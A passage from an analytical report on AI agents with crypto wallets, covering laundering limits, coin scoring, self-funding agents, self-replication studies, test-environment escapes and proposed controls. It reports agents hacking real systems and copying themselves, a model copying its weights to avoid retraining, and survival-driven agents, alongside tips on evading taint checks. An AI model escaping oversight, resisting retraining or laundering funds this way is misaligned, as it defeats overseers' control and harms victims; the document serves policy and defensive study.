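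More addresses also make published lists less useful. The FBI released the thieves' addresses two days after the theft, by which time a program that opens a wallet every 25 seconds could have opened nearly 7,000. Elliptic warns that a wallet can pass a check today and receive stolen funds a few hours later, so an exchange that checks each wallet only once will miss the stolen money.

Investigators also automate their work, and their software can follow money through 1,000 new wallets almost as easily as through ten because every transfer records the next address. TRM sends alerts to exchanges and other partners through its Beacon Network while the money is moving. Regular timing can also expose a launderer, and it was one reason Elliptic recognised the Binance laundering as automated. An agent could vary its timing, but it cannot remove its past payments from the ledger. The Bitfinex arrests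 suggest that a launderer has to avoid mistakes for years, because investigators may need to find only one.

The final conversion into ordinary money is also slow for reasons that better software can't easily fix. Elliptic expects that after using coinjoins, the Binance launderers will need services such as over-the-counter brokers, who arrange large trades privately. TRM's Ari Redbord thinks this could take months or even years. Although an agent can approach brokers at any hour, it can't increase the cash they have or are willing to risk, a limit that hardly matters when the sum is only $40,000.

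### Scoring coins by their history

Aldasoro and colleagues propose using the public transaction record to screen crypto when holders cash it out. Each wallet or amount of bitcoin would get a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for histories more closely linked to crime. Exchanges, stablecoin issuers and banks would refuse to cash out anything that scored below a threshold set by the authorities.

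The strictest version of the proposal would have off-ramps accept only money that had passed through wallets on an "allow list", whose owners had all completed identity checks. The agent's operator would then have to identify themselves before anyone could cash out the agent's money. The most permissive version would have off-ramps reject only money connected to known criminal addresses on a "deny list". Intermediate versions might require money to stay in approved wallets for six months, or set lower limits for wallets with poor scores.

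The bulletin doesn't specify a formula for the score. If the score were simply the percentage of clean money, the wallet with $38,000 of clean money and $2,000 of stolen money would score 95. With a threshold of 90, the operator could cash out all of it. But a launderer with $40,000 of stolen money would need to mix it with $360,000 of clean money to reach 90, which few could do.

The proposal works less well for stablecoins, which mix inside a wallet, than for bitcoin, which an analyst can trace back to its creation. Under the permissive version, off-ramps would therefore check whether a wallet had dealt directly with a listed address or was one step away from it. An agent could add steps for almost nothing, so only the stricter versions would be hard for it to evade. Aldasoro and colleagues expect criminals to respond by using mixers, dormant wallets and unregulated exchanges, and suggest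 lowering the scores of wallets that show these patterns.

Scoring could also hurt innocent people. A seller might accept $3 from an agent and later learn that the money was stolen. Anyone could lower a competitor's score by sending it stolen coins. A wrong grouping would lower the scores of strangers, who would need some way to appeal. Another objection is that people can't treat all dollars as equal if some trade at a discount because of their history. One alternative is to treat tokens like banknotes and protect whoever receives them in good faith. Aldasoro and colleagues reply that this would weaken users' duty of care to check what they accept.

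That duty would be easier for agents to meet than for people. Few people would look up a coin's history before selling a coffee, but a program can request a score in a fraction of a second and refuse the work if the score is low. The payer could still send the money, but the seller could keep it in a separate address or send it back.

The strongest argument for scoring is that it might affect even payments between self-custodied wallets. If sellers knew they couldn't cash out tainted money, they would have a reason to refuse it from an agent. The effect would be weaker on sellers who never cash out or who know an off-ramp that ignores the scores.

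### Crypto cards and offshore exchanges

Crypto cards are one such leak. The card company takes a customer's crypto and pays the shop in ordinary money through a card network. The shop sees an ordinary card payment and relies on the card company to have checked the customer. It has no practical way of noticing if the company checks badly, or if one business obtains many cards and passes them on to others. Such a card would also let an agent buy from the many sellers that don't accept crypto. Card limits make this a poor way to launder billions, but $40,000 could fit on a handful of cards. The card networks and the banks behind the cards can shut down a careless company, so pressuring them may work better than asking shops to investigate.

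Offshore exchanges can handle larger sums. Some operate from countries that have a Travel Rule law but have never enforced it, and others relocate when a regulator becomes interested in them. A small exchange may also hold an account at a bigger one, which then sees only the small exchange's name, not its customers' names. Investigators who trace money to such a business may wait months for an answer, or never get one.

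A stablecoin issuer can freeze an exchange's wallets. In March 2025, Tether froze about $28 million in wallets belonging to Garantex, a Russian exchange under US sanctions, as American, German and Finnish authorities took down its website. Garantex suspended its services, but much of its business soon reappeared at a new exchange, Grinex, which the United States sanctioned that August.

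## Agents that no person can stop

An agent whose key is held in an enclave is hardest to hold to account when its developer has disappeared and it earns enough to cover its running costs. Suppose a developer puts $40,000 of ether into such an agent, gives nobody the power to replace its program, and disappears. The agent sells market reports to other agents and pays for its own server. The police have no operator to question, no person can make the enclave sign a transaction, and ether has no issuer that could freeze it. FATF might even class the agent as truly decentralised, in which case FATF's standards would not apply.

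### The warning

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built to serve customers might escape its sandbox and copy itself. They also worry about agents with harmless goals, because training often rewards something slightly different from what the developer wanted, and because money and survival help with almost any goal. They leave open how anyone could detect and stop such an agent on infrastructure where no single party can intervene.

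Marino and Juels describe three ways crypto could make an agent more harmful and trace each to properties of blockchains. They apply all three to their example of an agent that launches a pyramid scheme.

| Source of harm | Property behind it | In the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No bank or government can halt a transfer (sovereignty), and nobody can undo one or delete a contract (immutability) | The contract can go on attracting victims after the agent has stopped |
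| Anonymity | Addresses carry no names (pseudonymity) | Nobody can find the agent, or count how many others run similar schemes |
| Automaticity | A contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so the parties need not trust each other | The agent can use the proceeds to hire people for further crimes |

Automaticity matters because someone who takes on a criminal job usually has to trust a stranger to pay and cannot sue for the fee. A contract that already holds the money removes the need for that trust, and the offer could outlast the agent that made it. But the contract needs confirmation that the job is done. For anything outside the blockchain, that confirmation comes from an oracle, whose operator can refuse to report. Automaticity therefore seems a smaller danger than the other two, at least for crimes in the physical world.

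### What the agent needs to keep running

The agent with $40,000 of ether depends on at least six things, most of which other people supply.

| What it needs | Who supplies it | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A model | An AI company, or whoever published a model for download | The AI company, but nobody if the agent has its own copy |
| Computing to run the model | A cloud company or another owner of suitable chips | That company or owner |
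| Hosting for its program and records | A company that rents out servers with protected hardware | The hosting company, or the data centre it uses |
| A working key | The enclave | The host, by switching off the server |
| Income | Customers, traders or donors | The customers, and any platform where the agent finds them |
| Someone who accepts its money | Sellers, exchanges and other off-ramps | Each of them, and the issuer if the money is a stablecoin |

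The company that hosts an agent like this can stop it in a minute, so "unstoppable" is too strong a word. But the host first has to learn that the agent is doing harm. The agent's payments may help, since regular payments for a server appear on the public ledger. Investigators who recognise the hosting company's address there can ask the company which machine the money pays for. They would have more trouble if the company ignored their request or had no office they could reach.

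No one can withdraw a model that the agent has downloaded, but the model still needs a computer to run on. If an AI company runs the model instead, it can read the agent's text, so it is better placed to notice harm than the agent's host, which mostly sees an ordinary program using electricity.

An abandoned agent can also fail without any police action. Its host may go bankrupt or replace the hardware, or a website it relies on may change its format. A developer would fix such problems in an afternoon, but an abandoned agent has to fix them itself, or it may stop running while it still holds money.

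### Whether an agent can pay its own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of independence for AI agents. At the first, a sponsor pays the agent's bills. At the second, the agent pays them from its own earnings, but its host can still switch it off. At the third, the agent runs copies of itself with several hosts. At the fourth, it can also revise its own code and strategy when conditions change.

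To reach the second level, the agent's expected revenue over some period must at least equal its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(servers) + *C*(transaction fees) + *C*(failed attempts)

An agent with enough savings can run for a long time without revenue. Renting a single chip that can run a fairly capable open model costs about $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, the $40,000 would last about three years if the price of ether held steady and the agent had no other costs. A developer could therefore keep the agent running by giving it enough money at the start.

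The evidence on earnings is thin. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who said that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. The chip alone would cost between $168 and $336 a week. They also cite the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in 2025, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2.

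An agent that does acceptable work on two projects in five could probably support itself if somebody brought it the work. The index does not test whether an agent can find clients, open an account on a freelance platform or collect its fee. Fable 5.2 is also a poor choice of model for an independent agent, because Anthropic runs it and can close the account the agent uses to access it.

### Whether models can copy themselves

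At the third level, Qu and colleagues expect a family of agents to persist if it starts new copies faster than others take them down. This condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee survival. In a standard model of random births and deaths, where each copy starts new ones at rate *s* and hosts shut each copy down at rate *d*, a family of *n* copies dies out with probability (*d*/*s*)ⁿ when *s* is greater than *d*. If *s* is twice *d*, a family that starts with one copy has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, and one that starts with ten has a chance of about 0.1 per cent. The model treats shutdowns as independent, but a cloud company that recognises one copy may close every similar account on the same day, so real families would be more likely to die out than the formula predicts.

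In August 2026 Allen and colleagues still described models copying themselves onto outside computers as out of reach, citing a 2025 study in which models managed many of the separate steps but not the whole sequence, and had particular trouble with identity checks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had already reported successful copying that May. Models were told to break into a test server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Both installed a copy of an open model because they had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A smaller open model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33 per cent of attempts. In one trial it spread without human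 help from one machine to three more, across four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The researchers had made this easy. Each server had one simple flaw and no defences, the agent knew where to find it, and it already had suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. Their agents also hijacked the servers instead of renting them, so they needed neither money nor an identity document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, says that models cannot reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. Together, these findings suggest that a model may currently find it easier to hijack a server than to rent one from a cloud company. If so, a wallet matters less to an escaped agent than the warnings about crypto imply. The owner of a hijacked server can still switch it off,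 and has more reason to do so than a host that receives rent.

The models in this experiment copied themselves because the researchers told them to, so the result doesn't show that models are inclined to do it unprompted. According to Air and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but reported no spontaneous attempts.

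Other researchers have produced such attempts by putting models under pressure. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents control of a computing cluster. In one scenario the workload grew, and the agent could legitimately handle it by making copies of itself, as long as it kept the number under control. More than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, but this is partly what a competent engineer would do. Many models never succeeded in a harder scenario where the agent faced termination. Claude 3 Opus behaved more worryingly in a 2024 study. After training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group.

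### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were looking for the answers to test problems, many of which no model had solved. They found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people responsible for security did not grasp what it meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems around 11 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", then stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible.

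Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a less deliberate escape. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were instructed to attack a fictional target and told incorrectly that they had no internet access. The earliest case dated from April, three months before Anthropic found it, and the two organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and its newest model stopped when it identified the target as real.

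One model needed a phone number to open an account, tried several ways to get money for one, and failed. It eventually managed without. Nobody had told it to raise money, so this is a small example of an agent seeking money as a step towards another goal, as ROME may have done when it mined crypto. It also shows that a lack of money can slow an agent down, since the same model could presumably have bought the number at once with the $40,000 wallet.

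Neither company reports that a model copied itself to an outside computer, and both could end the activity by stopping their own tests. But the agents ran for a worryingly long time before anyone who understood the problem knew about it. An agent that escaped with a wallet might do most of its damage during such a delay.

It was also clear in these cases whom to hold responsible. California has sued OpenAI, and the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions. The EU's AI Act exempts research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers tests that went wrong.

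### Released on purpose or loose by accident

An agent that someone releases on purpose can start with everything in the table of dependencies, because the developer chooses the model, pays the host, creates the key in an enclave and funds the wallet. An agent that escapes its developer's control starts with none of these, unless the developer had already given it a wallet, and its former owner is probably looking for it. If it runs on one of the largest models, it also needs specialised hardware that few companies have. For these reasons, someone is much more likely to have released the $40,000 agent on purpose than to have lost control of it.

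Automaton, an open-source agent from a project called Conway, is the nearest public example of an agent that no person can stop. Bankless, a crypto publication, reports that it watches its wallet, saves money when the balance is low and stops when the balance reaches zero. Bankless finds it "somewhat concerning" that the agent is designed to survive rather than to complete a task. The project's creator, Sigil, advertises "No human operator required", but has also announced buying more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's computing service. An agent that rents computing there depends on whoever runs those servers.

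Qu and colleagues think some developers would give up control of an agent that makes money, because an agent that doesn't rely on one platform is harder to shut down and may earn more over time. They also expect the first such agents to share a wallet with their developers or pay them part of the surplus. In that case the developer is still connected to the agent, and investigators can follow the payments. A developer who wants no profit, and releases an agent as an experiment or out of malice, leaves fewer traces. The best clue may then be the source of the first deposit into the agent's wallet.

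### Testing models before release

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before giving them wallets, to see whether the agents create scam contracts, hide their transactions or buy from illegal markets. They also want developers to test agents without wallets, which might learn to use crypto by themselves. They argue that access to crypto should itself count as a dangerous capability, the term AI companies use for an ability that could contribute to serious harm.

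Air and colleagues report that OpenAI's safety framework no longer makes releases depend on tests of self-replication, and that in 2026 Anthropic removed self-replication from the thresholds for one of its safeguard levels. These changes look premature given how quickly the success rates rose, although a company can still run the tests without tying a release to them.

Testing works best for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can add restrictions or withdraw the model later. Once a company has published a model's weights, others can train it not to refuse. Refusals are unreliable even without that training. GPT-5.4 refused the self-replication task in 56 per cent of runs and attempted it in the rest. The tests are also risky, because agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems while the companies were testing the agents' abilities.

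### Off-switches in agents' contracts

Stopping an agent does not stop a contract it has already put on a blockchain. Marino and Juels therefore suggest that such contracts include an off-switch, a function that lets a chosen person suspend them. In the pyramid scheme with 300 participants, using the off-switch after the first 100 had paid would have saved the other 200 people $1,000 each.

The switch has to be in the code from the start. A wallet company or the maker of an agent toolkit could require this in contracts that agents create through its product. This would help when an agent launches a harmful contract by mistake or because nobody is supervising it, but a developer who wanted an unstoppable contract would use other tools. The switch also gives its holder power over other people's money, so honest users have to trust the holder, and thieves have a new target. A switch that can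 only suspend new deposits would be safer than one that can also move funds.

Marino and Juels want to apply such controls only to agents, because the crypto community would resist broader ones. But they warn that nobody can reliably tell an agent's address from a person's. So the controls would have to start with the agents that wallet companies already know about, which need them least.

Their proposal that stablecoin companies require human approval for unusual payments would work like a temporary freeze on such payments by abandoned agents. An ordinary operator would confirm the payment on a phone, but an agent without an operator would have nobody to ask, so the payment would be held unless the agent persuaded or deceived somebody into approving it. The proposal would not affect payments in ether.

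### Customer checks by computing companies

Every agent has to run somewhere, so computing companies could screen their customers as banks do. They could ask customers who they are and look for accounts that software opens and pays for without any sign of a person. Qu and colleagues favour such measures over rules aimed at the agents. They suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, making fully automated purchases harder, and checking for a human at sensitive points.

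Models had difficulty with identity checks in 2025, which is encouraging for now. A check at the start would also record the developer's name before that person disappeared. It would work whatever the agent pays with, which matters for ether and other assets that no one can freeze.

The checks would burden the many legitimate customers who rent computing by the hour. They would also catch only agents that rent, and miss those that run on a developer's home computer or on a server the agent has broken into. A sensible compromise might be to require identification only from customers who rent chips powerful enough to run a capable model. That threshold would have to fall over time, because smaller models keep improving.

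Qu and colleagues answer that such controls affect how common these agents are, not whether they exist. That is probably right, but regulators rarely eliminate a problem entirely. If checks reduced the number of abandoned agents from 1,000 to ten, investigators would have far more time for each.

### Old harms with a new actor

Marino and Juels discuss three objections to their argument. One is that blockchains are less sovereign, anonymous and permanent than people claim, because exchanges identify customers, issuers freeze stablecoins, and Ethereum's users once agreed to reverse a theft. They accept that these limits reduce the dangers, and point out that their proposed controls rely on the same limits. Another objection is that fears about AI in general are exaggerated and that better training will make agents safe. They concede that this may be true.

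The third objection is that these are old blockchain harms carried out by a new actor. People were launching pyramid schemes through smart contracts years before anyone gave a language model a wallet, and Tornado Cash's pools kept running without AI. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate on a huge scale, make mistakes, adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave them and develop dangerous abilities. They think combining such agents with crypto creates something new.

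The point about scale is the weakest part of this reply. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 moved money through about 12,000 wallets, and Elliptic's co-founder thought they were using ordinary automation. Mistakes are not new either, since people already send bitcoin to the wrong address. The point about intermediate goals is stronger. A scam contract repeats the same scheme until people stop falling for it, but an agent whose scheme has failed can think of another. With an old contract, a person had also always chosen the fraud. An abandoned agent might choose one years after its developer had left, and a prosecutor who found that developer might have nothing to charge them with.
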